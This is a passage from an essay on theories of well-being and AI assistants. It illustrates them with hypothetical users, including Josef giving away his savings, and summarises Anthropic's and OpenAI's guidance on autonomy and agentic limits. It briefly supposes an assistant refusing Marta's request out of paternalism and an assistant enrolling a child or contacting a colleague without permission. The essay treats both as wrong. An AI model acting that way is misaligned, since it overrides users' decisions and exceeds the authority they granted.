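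The theories of well-being therefore matter less for whether an assistant should help than for what it can honestly say about the result. It can tell Marta that her appeal has paid for the surgery, but the further claim that the surgery has made her own life better is false under most of the restricted theories.

Respecting people's choices is different from promoting their well-being, as Darwall's distinction between respect and care implies. If an assistant refused to help Marta with the appeal because she had nothing to gain from it, the refusal might reflect concern for her well-being, but it would disregard her right to spend her time and money on someone else.

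### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published on 21 January, describes the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. It asks Claude to consider five things when helping someone:

- Immediate desires, meaning what the person wants from this interaction, read neither too literally nor too liberally.
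- Final goals, meaning the deeper objectives behind the request. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices.
- Background desiderata, meaning unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language already in use.
- Autonomy, including users' right to decide matters within their own lives.
- Well-being, including users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

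A final goal in this sense need not be an intrinsic desire. Most people, for example, want a working program only as a means to something else. Anthropic lists well-being separately from desires and goals, so an assistant could give users everything they were aiming for and still neglect their well-being. This distinction is consistent with the restricted desire theories, but also with hedonism and objective-list theories.

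Anthropic refers to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life instead of choosing among such theories. People generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of care. This guidance applies mainly to how an assistant treats the user. It would help Claude avoid flattering Marta about her novel, but it doesn't settle whether a law she will never hear about can benefit her.

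Anthropic's guidance on reliance is more useful for cases where the assistant succeeds at a task on the user's behalf. Under this guidance, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. By the same reasoning, Claude could write Marta's letter to her landlord for her, but should be more careful with her novel if she has said she wants to become a better writer. This test resembles theories that count only informed desires, although Anthropic uses it to judge reliance, not to define well-being.

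Anthropic also distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude acts from other people whose interests it should consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. In Marta's dispute, Claude would therefore argue her side, but it should not deceive the landlord. It should also consider her son's interests, even though she is the one making the request.

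Anthropic hopes that people will leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off. But Marta may feel pleased with her submission on the foreign law whether or not the parliament passes the law. Under the unrestricted theory, the parliament's decision affects her well-being long after the conversation ends.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (revised 27 October 2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It should also consider users' long-term goals without pursuing goals they have neither stated nor implied. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not contact the colleague on its own initiative.

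OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for users under 18 in December 2025. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The main changes it lists do not concern adult users' goals or best interests, though both revisions also included minor edits.

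For tasks with many steps, OpenAI requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, including which smaller goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must ask for approval. The assistant has to stay within those limits even when exceeding them seems best for the user. If Marta has asked only for a schooling plan, the assistant can recommend a school and ask to enrol her son, but it should not enrol him without her permission, however good the school is.

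OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity. For most people, the preference that humanity flourish is a remote desire. If users have it as an intrinsic desire, the unrestricted theory implies that every improvement in the lives of distant strangers makes those users slightly better off. OpenAI does not claim this. It uses the assumption to help the assistant interpret ambiguous requests.

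OpenAI also does not want the assistant to act on that preference without instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously, and gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, had similarly described the aim as helping users make their own best decisions. This includes understanding their goals and giving critical feedback, but not steering them towards an agenda.

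### Giving away one's savings

Suppose Josef, who is 58, asks an assistant to transfer his savings of $60,000 to the appeal for the stranger's surgery. He wants the stranger to walk again, entirely for the stranger's sake, with an intensity of 20. He also wants to retire at 65 (intensity 8) and to stay in his flat (intensity 7). The gift would pay for the surgery, but he would have to work past 65 and move somewhere cheaper.

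| | Josef gives the money | Josef keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted theory | 20 − 8 − 7 = +5 | −20 + 8 + 7 = −5 |
| Barrett's theory | −8 − 7 = −15 | 8 + 7 = +15 |

The gift makes Josef better off by 10 points on the unrestricted theory and worse off by 30 on Barrett's. The Success Theory and Overvold's condition give the same totals as Barrett's, because they too exclude the desire for the stranger's recovery and count the other two. On von Kriegstein's view, Josef's willingness to give up his savings shows great commitment, so the recovery would benefit him considerably, though perhaps not enough to make up for what he loses.

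An assistant designed only to promote Josef's well-being would encourage the gift if the unrestricted theory were correct and discourage it if Barrett's were. Both policies give too little weight to the fact that the money is his. He may understand that the gift is bad for him and make it anyway, as people do when they sacrifice something for others.

Before Josef decides, the assistant can still check that the appeal is genuine and find out whether the stranger's insurance already covers the surgery. These facts matter on every view, since a fraudulent appeal would cost Josef his savings without helping the stranger. The assistant can also estimate how the gift would affect his retirement and ask whether he has considered giving less. OpenAI tells assistants to take special care over actions that are hard to reverse, so the assistant should confirm the amount and the recipient before sending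 any money.

If Josef still wants to give, both companies' guidance favours respecting his decision. The assistant should not make the decision easier by assuring him that generosity always benefits the giver. If he asks whether he will be better off, it can tell him what he is likely to lose and add that people disagree about whether the stranger's recovery would benefit Josef or only the stranger.

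Respecting Josef's choice assumes that he is able to make one. People in a manic episode sometimes give away money they badly need. OpenAI says that it extended the *Model Spec*'s guidance on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of mania and delusion, and that responses should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs. If Josef writes that he hasn't slept for four days and that the money will come back to him tenfold, the assistant has good reason not to make the transfer and to encourage him to talk to someone he trusts.

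The choice also has to be Josef's to make. Anthropic describes users' autonomy as covering decisions within their own life and purview. If half of the $60,000 belongs to his wife, he can't decide alone to give it away, even if the gift would be good for him.
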